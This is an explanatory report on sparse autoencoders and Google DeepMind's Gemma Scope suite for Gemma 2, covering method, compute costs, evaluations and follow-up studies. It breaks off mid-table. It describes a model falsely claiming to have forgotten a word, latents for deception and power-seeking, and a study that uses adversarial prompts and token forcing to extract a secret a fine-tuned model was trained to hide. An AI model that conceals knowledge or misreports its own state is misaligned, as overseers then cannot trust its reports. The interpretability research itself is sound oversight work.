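# Gemma Scope and the rise and deprioritisation of sparse autoencoders

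## How sparse autoencoders work and why researchers wanted them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to rebuild the internal numbers of a larger network from a few entries of a big dictionary. Researchers use SAEs to look for the concepts a language model uses to process text. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models. Eight months later, the same team reported that SAEs had performed worse than simpler methods on a practical task and stopped most of its fundamental research on them.

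Sparse autoencoders are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the mechanisms a network learns and mostly do not know what those mechanisms are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard: someone who understands a mechanism can use that knowledge to predict the network's behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network.

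### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. A token's list at a given point in the model is called its activation at that point. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, an activation between layers has 768 numbers, and you can picture it as an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions.

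Each layer reads from a running sum of activations, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. Replacing it with a poor copy therefore damages everything downstream, whereas doing the same to one layer's output does limited harm because a single layer usually contributes a small fraction of the sum. Most early SAE work on larger models studied the residual stream at one layer.

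Layers also contain neurons, simple units that each output one number. Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who sees that second neuron activate learns very little about the text.

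The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents concepts, or features, as directions in the space of activations, and has more features than the space has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions holds only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Features packed this way interfere with each other slightly, which is tolerable if few are present at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that without this sparsity, the interference would cancel any gain from the packing. Text plausibly meets the condition, since a passage may concern Korean grammar, suspension bridges or division by zero, but hardly ever all three. Each neuron is one axis of the space, so many unrelated features can have a small component along it.

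All this is conjecture to some degree, including the premise that features are directions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of that premise, that some concepts are directions, from a strong version, that all of them are. The weak version has a fair amount of support, but studies have shown that the strong version is false for some models.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models whose neurons each responded to a single feature. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be on at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several features. A toy case shows why. Four features occur equally often and never together, each predicts a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron comes on for only the first feature, the model gets that case right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of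 the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it comes on for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. The researchers therefore turned to recovering the features after training, from a model whose neurons are still polysemantic.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each entry in the dictionary. These entries are the latents, and their number is the SAE's width, which is usually much larger than the length of x. Most of the encoder's outputs are zero, meaning that those latents are off. Each latent has a direction, and the decoder multiplies every direction by its latent's number and adds up the results to get x̂, the rebuilt activation:

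f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is the function that turns most latents off. The columns of D are the latents' directions. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for these learned entries and "feature" for the concepts the model itself may represent. Earlier papers use "feature" for both, but the distinction matters because much of the later dispute is about whether latents match the model's own features.

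Training adjusts the weights over billions of activations to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents that are on)

The first term squares and adds up the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each active latent. The L0 is the average number of active latents per token, so a low L0 means a sparse SAE. Without the penalty, an SAE with enough latents could trivially copy the activation number by number.

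Recovering thousands of latent values from a few hundred numbers is impossible in general unless we assume that almost all the values are zero. Even then, finding an exact solution is computationally intractable in the worst case. An SAE approximates the solution using relatively little compute. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because a stronger method might find features that the language model itself cannot extract. An SAE is only about as powerful as one of the model's own layers.

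### An example by hand

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x = (3, 4), and an SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and a penalty of 0.5 per active latent. The first two latents can rebuild x exactly, since 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4). The error is zero, so the loss is the penalty for two active latents, which is 1.0. The third latent can also rebuild x exactly on its own, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and the loss is then 0.5.

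Suppose now that the model represents two separate concepts, "red" and "triangle", with one coordinate for each. The first two latents are then correct, and the third is a composite, "red triangle". Training still favours the composite because it gives the same reconstruction with one active latent instead of two.

By itself, the composite beats the pair only while its squared error is below 0.5. If the first coordinate is 3, the second must be between about 2.8 and 5.2. For the activation (3, 1), the composite's closest reconstruction is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), with a squared error of 3.24, so the pair does much better. Width is also limited, and a latent used for red triangles is unavailable for anything else. Composites should therefore appear where a combination is common and its proportions are fairly steady. The loss doesn't measure how the model later uses the activation,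 so we can't conclude from a low loss that the latents are the model's features.

The extreme case of this problem is an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. In the OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues observe that such an SAE could rebuild every activation perfectly, with a latent for every point in the space, but would reveal no structure. Sharkey and colleagues count composites and feature absorption, where a specialised latent takes over part of a general one's work, among the signs that sparsity is an imperfect stand-in for interpretability.

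The same example shows how Gemma Scope's encoder works. The composite latent should activate for the red triangle, (3, 4), but not for plain red, (3, 0), or plain triangle, (0, 4). If its encoder measures how far each activation points along (0.6, 0.8), it gets 5 for the red triangle, 1.8 for plain red and 3.2 for plain triangle. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU as σ, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Measurements below the threshold become zero, and those above it stay unchanged. With a threshold of 4, the composite latent outputs 5 for the red triangle and zero for the other two. The two simple latents must stay off for the red triangle, which is possible because the encoder's weights need not match the decoder's directions.

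Earlier SAEs used plain ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. They penalised the sum of the latents' values, known as the L1 penalty, because the number of active latents changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues described a side effect of this penalty called shrinkage. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit in the example, lowering the composite from 5 to 4.75 adds 0.0625 in squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.125. The SAE therefore learns to underestimate the values of active latents. Their remedy separates the decision about which latents are on from the estimate of how strong they are. JumpReLU does much the same with a threshold, which its designers train using an approximate slope. Gao and colleagues instead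 used TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for every token and turns the rest off. Lieberum and colleagues preferred JumpReLU because it performed slightly better and lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of a model component from that component's input.

### Labels, probes and steering

Training produces numbered latents without labels. To label one, a researcher runs a lot of text through the model, collects the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. With millions of latents, language models have to do most of this reading. The resulting label is a guess. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats it as a hypothesis that should predict when the latent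 activates in new text, including text chosen to resemble the concept without containing it.

A latent's label can be wrong because the latent activates where the concept is absent or stays inactive where it is present. Bricken and colleagues checked for both errors in a latent they labelled "Arabic script". Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. However, the latent missed some occurrences of the Arabic prefix for "the", where a second latent activated instead. Automatic scoring can hide errors of this kind. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the much broader explanation "stop" still scored highly. They expect such mistakes to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

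Someone who already knows which concept to look for can use a linear probe instead of an SAE. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one property from an activation. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, then adds the products and an offset. A positive total means yes. A probe for "triangle" in the example might take the second coordinate and subtract 2, so that (3, 4) scores 2 and (3, 0) scores −2. A common measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. A harder test uses out-of-distribution data, which differ in kind from the training examples. Probes are the natural baseline for SAEs, meaning the simpler method that an SAE has to beat on the same task.

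Steering changes what a model does by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. For example, adding 2 × (1, 0) to (3, 4) gives (5, 4), a redder triangle. The direction can be a latent's, or it can be found by subtracting the average activation on texts without some property from the average on texts with it. If a researcher changes one SAE latent and puts the rebuilt activation back into the model, the model also loses the reconstruction error, which is the part of the original activation that the SAE failed to capture. The result then combines the effect of the edit with the effect of that loss. To avoid this, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe keeping the original activation and adding only the change that the edit makes.

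*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's follow-up to the 2023 paper, gives two advantages of SAEs over these methods. First, an SAE is trained once and yields millions of directions, whereas each probe needs its own labelled data. Second, an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. For example, the researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although it cannot do this. One of the latents active just before its reply was for internal conflict. When the researchers raised that latent to twice its usual maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget.

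Templeton and colleagues also built directions for several concepts, for comparison with the latents, by subtracting activations on negative examples from activations on positive ones. They could not interpret these directions from the texts that activated them most, and in most cases could not steer with them either. But they built the directions from only the handful of examples they had used to find the latents, far fewer than a probe built for practical use would normally be trained on. They left open whether the latents' advantage would matter in practice.

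### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trace the mathematics behind sparse autoencoders to work on sparse coding in the 1990s, when researchers learned to describe signals, particularly images, as combinations of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Others applied dictionary learning to language models in 2021. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, published in September 2023, came from a small project supported by research grants, donated computing, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

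Bricken and colleagues followed in October with a much more detailed study of a deliberately tiny model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations and concentrated on an SAE with 4,096 latents. The Arabic-script latent comes from this work. No single neuron corresponded to it, but a second model, trained from a different random start, had a latent whose activity correlated with it at 0.91. When the researchers pinned the latent at its highest observed value, the model's continuation of the numbers 1 to 10 changed as expected from its label. This result matters because the SAE had learned only from activations, with no information about their effects on the output.

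It was still unclear whether SAEs would work on a commercial model. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, though the SAEs had been trained without pictures. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its maximum activation, the model identified itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to many kinds of programming error. Raising its activation made the model report an error in correct code. Lowering it on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the error.

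They also found latents for deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and biological weapons, which explains much of the interest from people who worry about AI safety. A latent might reveal that a model plans to deceive its users even when its text doesn't. The researchers warned against concluding too much from these latents, since a model trained on many stories about liars will represent lying whether or not it lies.

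OpenAI's version came a month later. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They used TopK and made some changes to training to keep the latents in use. Only 7% were dead, meaning that they never activated across 10 million tokens, compared with about 65% in Anthropic's largest SAE.

Researchers built wider autoencoders because they hoped to find a complete list of a model's features. Bricken and colleagues had argued that the space of a model's possible internal states grows exponentially with the model's size, and they saw no way to search or enumerate it unless it could be broken into pieces that people could understand one at a time. With a full list of these pieces, researchers could in principle check whether a dangerous concept was active, or show that a model was not using it. Gao and colleagues likewise wrote that autoencoders must be very large "to recover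 all relevant features".

The 2024 results fell far short of this. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Rarer concepts needed wider dictionaries, and the trend implied that an SAE would need roughly a billion live latents to represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The team thought it likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, and that finding the rest with existing methods would take far more computing power than training the model had. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million latents but still left out a good deal that the model was using. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstructions, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

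Few people outside the two companies could investigate any of this. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were proprietary, and Anthropic withheld the size of its model and the units on some of its graphs. OpenAI published its code, a full set of SAEs for the old and tiny GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing the GPT-4 latents. But users of the website could not run the model on new text, edit a latent, or train a probe on the same activations to compare it with the SAE. To do that, outside researchers needed a capable open-weights model with SAEs trained on it, and most could not afford to train a full set themselves.

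## The Gemma Scope release of 2024

Gemma Scope came out on 31 July 2024. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total, though Lieberum and colleagues expect many of the latents to overlap. The Gemma 2 models, which anyone can download, have roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

### What the release contains

Each layer of Gemma 2 has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. In the two smaller models, DeepMind trained SAEs at three sites in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer adds its results. In the largest model, it trained them at only three points in the residual stream.

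| Model | Widths | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16,000 and 65,000 | All three sites in every layer |
| | 32,000, 131,000, 262,000 and 524,000 | Residual stream, layer 12 |
| | 1 million | Residual stream, layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16,000 and 131,000 | All three sites in every layer |
| | 32,000, 65,000, 262,000 and 524,000 | Residual stream, layer 20 |
| | 1 million | Residual stream, layers 9, 20 and 31 |
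| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | 131,000 | Residual stream, layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 16,000 and 131,000 | Residual stream, layers 9, 20 and 31 |

The widths are rounded powers of two. The 126 SAEs of width 131,000 on Gemma 2 9B contain about half of all the latents. DeepMind trained several versions of each SAE at different sparsity levels, for a total of over 2,000 SAEs.

The release includes SAEs of several widths at a single layer for studying feature splitting, where one broad latent in a narrow SAE splits into several specialised ones in a wider SAE. It also includes transcoders for every MLP in Gemma 2 2B. These transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than the MLP SAEs did at the same sparsity, the reverse of an earlier result on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues offered several possible reasons, including a bug in their own code or in the earlier work.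 DeepMind nevertheless used transcoders again in Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The SAEs have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, so anyone may use, change and redistribute them, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. The Gemma 2 models have a separate licence written by Google. The project's landing page links to a tutorial on loading the SAEs, another on training new ones, and Mishax, the internal DeepMind tool that Lieberum and colleagues used to read activations out of Gemma 2.

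People who don't write code can use a demo on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Lieberum and colleagues present the demo as a beginner's introduction to interpretability, and it also lets users steer the model. It uses one SAE with 16,000 latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. An average of 71 latents are active per token.

### The computing cost

Lieberum and colleagues report in their paper that Gemma Scope took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In their announcement, they give the amount as about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B. These figures agree. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners (2020)*, the GPT-3 paper, gives a total of 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²².

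The total for Gemma 2 9B has to be worked out. The GPT-3 paper counts six operations per parameter for each training token, two for running the model and four for working out how to adjust it. In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's Gemma Team reports 8 trillion training tokens and 8.32 billion parameters, leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers. The total is therefore

6 × (8.32 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.0 × 10²³

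and 15% of it is 6.0 × 10²². This leaves out the work of a larger model whose predictions Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate, as the announcement's figure also does.

An SAE with 131,000 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million weights, and DeepMind trained it on 8 billion tokens. By the same rule, this takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, so the SAE takes about a day to train at that speed. No single SAE needed an especially large amount of compute, but DeepMind trained more than 2,000 of them.

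### Why storage was harder

An SAE learns from a language model's activations, and producing them requires running the model. Running Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly three times as many as training the SAE above. Repeating this for every SAE would have taken more compute than training all the SAEs. DeepMind instead saved the activations to disk and reused them, which also let the team retrain SAEs at different sparsity levels at any time.

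However, activations take up far more space than text. Stored at four bytes per token, 8 billion tokens of text fit into 32 gigabytes. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, each token becomes 3,584 numbers of four bytes each:

(8 × 10⁹) × 3,584 × 4 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is 115 terabytes for one site in one layer. Gemma 2 9B has 126 such sites and Gemma 2 2B has 78 smaller ones, for a total of about 17 pebibytes (a pebibyte is about 1,126 terabytes). The widest SAEs needed 16 billion tokens, and the team kept some activations in reserve, which brought the total to about 20 pebibytes.

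The disks also had to be fast. SAEs are shallow, so each training step is short, and a single run on Gemma 2 9B needed more than a gibibyte of new data every second. The team often trained several SAEs on the same activations at once, so it built servers that read each batch from disk once and passed it to all the runs. If a run fell behind, the servers reread the data for it.

### What a university would have paid

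Lieberum and colleagues do not give a price. The estimate here is this report's own, based on public prices, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a study of what academics can afford to train, gives the top speed of an A100, a common data-centre chip, as 310 trillion operations per second. It puts the cost of renting a machine with eight A100s from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, or $1.86 per chip per hour. If a university paid the same rate, ran the chips at half their top speed, as DeepMind managed on its own chips, and had no failed runs, the 6 × 10²² operations would take about 108,000 chip-hours and cost about $200,000. This estimate also assumes that the university could train in 16-bit arithmetic, on which the top speed is based, although DeepMind used 32-bit.

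Storage would cost more. Google Cloud charges about 2 cents per gibibyte per month (*Cloud Storage pricing*), so storing 20 pebibytes would cost about $420,000 a month. If the university kept everything for three months, the whole project would cost about $1.5 million.

A group willing to wait could do it for much less by storing the activations for one site, training all of that site's SAEs, then deleting the activations and running Gemma again for the next site. One site costs about $2,100 a month to store, and each new run of Gemma 2 9B costs about $440. The total would be a little over $300,000, but the work would take an eight-chip machine two years. Storage had a much larger advantage in DeepMind's own calculations, where Lieberum and colleagues found that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They add that the numbers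 depend on the infrastructure, and Google presumably pays much less for disks than its customers do.

Neither total includes salaries, and both are far beyond most academic budgets. In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. On four A100s, training the SAEs in Gemma Scope would take about three years, even with the activations already on disk. The survey's percentages are rough, because it was small and spread by word of mouth and social media, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

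On the same assumptions, running Gemma 2 9B and training a single SAE of width 131,000 takes about 320 chip-hours, or a little over three days on four A100s, and costs about $600. A university group that could store the activations, or use them as they were produced, could therefore afford to study one layer of a model this size, but not to follow a computation through all 42 layers, which was the work Lieberum and colleagues most wanted to make possible.

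The shortage has continued. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, still cite the 2024 survey for what computing resources academics can use. They also report that leading US research universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on the country's shared national resources between 2014 and 2023.

### How good the SAEs were

The paper's main test replaces the activations at one site with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse Gemma becomes at predicting the next token. Wider SAEs harmed prediction less at the same L0, and SAEs with more active latents harmed it less than sparser ones. Residual-stream SAEs harmed it most, as one would expect since every later layer depends on the residual stream, although they failed to reconstruct about the same share of the variation in activations as SAEs at the other sites.

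Across types of text, the SAEs did the least damage on mathematics problems, which are very formulaic, and the most on the proceedings of the European Parliament, which are in many languages. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that this is because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text.

For safety research, it matters more whether the SAEs work on a chat model. Nearly all of them were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, which has no training in following instructions, whereas most people use chat versions. The team had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses and used them to test SAEs trained on the base model against SAEs trained on the chat model. The base-model SAEs damaged predictions almost as little as the chat-model SAEs, but left noticeably more of the activations unexplained. The team guesses that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old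 features, and that the new features it adds have little effect on the next token. If so, measuring damage to predictions could miss the features that distinguish a chat model from its base.

None of these measurements shows whether a person can understand the latents. For that, Lieberum and colleagues relied on two studies in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), which introduced the JumpReLU SAE. In one study, five people each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, without knowing which type of SAE it came from. After looking at text that activated the latent, they answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it mostly stood for one thing. JumpReLU latents scored about the same as latents from two rival designs. Only 135 of the 405 judgements were about JumpReLU latents, and these are the human evidence for a release with 30 million latents.

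The other study used Google's Gemini Flash model in place of people. Gemini read passages marked with a latent's activations and wrote an explanation of the latent. It then used the explanation to predict the activation on every token, and the researchers measured the correlation between its predictions and the real values. They did this for 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. The three designs again scored similarly, with JumpReLU slightly ahead of the gated design and slightly behind TopK.

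This was an easy test because Gemini made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanation, so an explanation could score well without holding for any other text. The researchers also tested an untrained SAE with random weights. It scored much lower than the trained SAEs but still clearly above zero, so some of a trained SAE's score doesn't depend on what it learned.

Both studies compared SAEs only with other SAEs. They suggest that DeepMind lost little interpretability by choosing JumpReLU, but they give no reason to prefer SAEs to a linear probe or any other method. DeepMind had used about a fifth as much computation on SAEs as it took to train GPT-3, yet Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that there was no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called the science of evaluating SAEs "still in its infancy" and said it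 was unclear whether their interpretability scores had much to do with usefulness.

### What DeepMind wanted from the release

By then SAEs were the main interest of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In an April 2024 progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them. In August, DeepMind's safety researchers listed interpretability as one of their three "big bets" of the previous year and a half.

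In its announcement, the Gemma Scope team said it hoped to "make Gemma 2 the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". The August post explained that Gemma 2 was suitable because its models were small enough for academics to work with fairly easily but large enough to do things worth explaining. The team wanted outsiders to move from tiny models to modern ones and to work on practical problems such as hallucinations, where a model makes things up, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. In the longer run, it hoped interpretability would help prevent AI agents from deceiving or manipulating people.

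Google also promoted Gemma Scope as part of a product launch. In the post *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced it as one of three additions to the Gemma 2 family, alongside the new 2B model and a set of safety filters. They promised developers "unprecedented transparency" into how the models make decisions. The technical paper, which shares two authors with the post, calls SAEs "still an immature technique" with many problems to solve before they can be used in this way.

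### The list of open problems

The paper ends with 25 research questions, grouped under six headings, that DeepMind was asking outsiders to work on. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote them.

The questions under "Deepening our understanding of SAEs" are about the latents themselves, such as whether researchers can match a latent in one layer with a latent in the next, and why broad latents split as SAEs get wider. Another is how to measure how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

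"Scalable circuit analysis" explains why DeepMind covered every layer. A circuit is a group of connected parts in a model that carry out a task. Earlier researchers had traced circuits through SAE latents in small models, and Nanda asked how to do the same in larger ones. He suggested looking for the procedure that Gemma 2 2B uses to add numbers. He also asked whether transcoders could reveal circuits from the model's weights alone, which would hold for every input instead of only the examples a researcher had tried.

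Another heading covers using SAEs to study older questions in interpretability: what further training changes inside a model, what happens when a model reasons step by step in writing, and whether a model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt is learning something or only activating a circuit it already had. Under "Improvements to SAEs", Nanda asked how SAEs could handle features that form a circle instead of a single direction, or that neurons in several layers produce together. He also asked how far researchers could reduce the numerical precision of SAEs so that they use fewer computing resources.

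The remaining nine questions are about whether the method works at all. Five are under "Red-teaming SAEs", which means looking for their faults. The first is whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model. Others are how well claims about interpretable latents stand up to scrutiny, and whether SAEs combine unrelated features into one latent, like the "red triangle" latent, because this increases sparsity. Nanda also asked whether models have features that are not directions, which an SAE could not represent.

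The last four are about using SAEs on real-world tasks, "compared to fair baselines". They include detecting and fixing jailbreaks, finding new ones, and using SAEs to clean up the directions that other methods produce. One is a direct comparison between steering with SAE latents and steering with directions found without an SAE. Linear probes do not appear in the list, although a probe is the obvious baseline for detecting jailbreaks.

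## Studies that used Gemma Scope to find something new

*Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the second suite, credits the first suite with enabling research on hallucination, on secrets known by a model, and on training safer models. The first two match published studies that used Gemma Scope's SAEs. One studied how Gemma 2 recognises names it knows, and the other how to extract a secret from a model trained to keep it. The closest match for the third is concept ablation fine-tuning, a way to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept.

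All three projects came out of the MATS training programme, with advisers from DeepMind. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote the papers on names and secrets. Those papers give no affiliation for them, but *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for the second suite, lists both under Google. The Google DeepMind team writes in its December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it supervised the projects on names and fine-tuning. Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso, who led the study of names, had also tested Gemma Scope before its release, and the release paper thanks them. These studies therefore show what people close to the team could do with the suite, but are weaker evidence that outsiders found it useful.

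### Names the model knows

A chat model asked about an obscure basketball player may say that it doesn't know, or it may invent a birthplace. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) looked inside Gemma 2 for something that affects which response the model gives.

In "Do I Know This Entity?", Ferrando et al. asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about nearly 35,000 players, films, cities and songs from the open database Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got everything wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. They then used Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs for every layer to record which latents were active at the last token of each name.

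Each latent's score was the difference between how often it was active on known and unknown names. For example, a latent active on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.75 for detecting unknown players. The researchers calculated scores separately for players, films, cities and songs and ranked each latent by its lowest score, so a latent that worked only for players would rank low. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

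The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent activated on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two latents distinguished the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

On ordinary web text, the researchers found almost no correlation between these latents' activity and how predictable a token is. They checked because famous names are easier to predict, so the latents might have been responding only to predictability. They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name latent was active on 53% of them in the 2B model and 55% in the 9B model, compared with 6% and 22% for the known-name latent. The difference is in the expected direction, but the unknown-name latent still missed nearly half of the songs, perhaps partly because new songs can share titles with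 older ones.

The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name latent's direction made the model refuse almost every time. Editing the model's weights so that no part could write in that direction made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. They also steered with ten random latents as a control.

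This is good evidence that the latents are connected to something the model uses, because the search for them did not favour latents that would change refusals in the chat model. It used only names and the base model, which has no training in when to refuse.

The steering was crude, however. The added direction was about twice as long as the activation. When the researchers varied the strength for a question about a player called Leo Barnhorst, the model could find no information at 400 but called him a professional soccer player at 500. The main experiment used strengths between 400 and 550. The effects were also weaker in the 9B model. The researchers repeated the work in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, another free suite, and found that the known-name latent did not reduce refusals there.

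Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a mechanism. To recall a fact, Gemma uses attention to move information from the name to the end of the question. Steering with the unknown-name latent reduced attention to the name, which would make the fact harder to retrieve. In the 2B model, the reduction was significantly larger than with a random latent in nine out of ten comparisons. In the 9B model, this was true in only one out of ten comparisons for the latent that best separates known from unknown names, but in nine for the second-best.

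A probe would very probably have detected known names too. The researchers had labelled thousands of names before they looked at any latents, and they could easily have trained a probe on those labels. As they point out, Gottesman and Geva had already trained probes on the activations of names, and the probes' performance tracked how accurately a model answered questions about those names. The researchers could also have found a direction to steer with by subtracting the average activation on known names from the average on unknown ones. That direction might have worked as well as the latent, but the study compared its latents only with random latents and random directions.

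The idea came from the SAEs. According to Google DeepMind, the students found the latents by chance while using SAEs to study hallucination. The team values the study more as evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery than for what it revealed about hallucination. But in the same post, the team says that comparing against baselines is crucial for work whose main contribution is a method. A fair comparison here would need a second group to look for the causes of hallucination without SAEs, which is much harder to arrange than training a probe.

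The free suite mattered a great deal to this study because the search covered every layer. Training a wide SAE for each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers would have cost about $25,000, based on the earlier estimate of about $600 per SAE and excluding failed runs.

In the same paper, the researchers also found a latent that predicted whether a chat model's answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73, but this result depended less on Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope has no SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so they got this figure from the older Gemma 2B, using an SAE from another source. They saw a similar separation between right and wrong answers in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, for which Gemma Scope does have SAEs.

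### Secrets a model keeps

The work on secrets began with *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether someone could recover a secret word from a model trained not to say it. The researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the party game Taboo, giving hints about a word without saying it. Each copy had a different word, which appeared nowhere in its training conversations or its prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give.

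The researchers used one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 32, with 16,000 latents. They averaged each latent's activation over the model's response, took the strongest ones and translated them into words with a lookup table. For example, when the secret was "smile", latent 9936, which corresponded to that word, was strongly active on several tokens of the hints.

Their main comparison was with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer and shows which tokens the model would predict from it. The logit lens needs access to the model's activations but no extra training. They also tried text-only methods, including token forcing, where the researcher writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret word is", and lets the model continue.

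| Method | Models whose word it found at least once in ten prompts | Share of all prompts on which it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Token forcing before the game | 15% | 2% |
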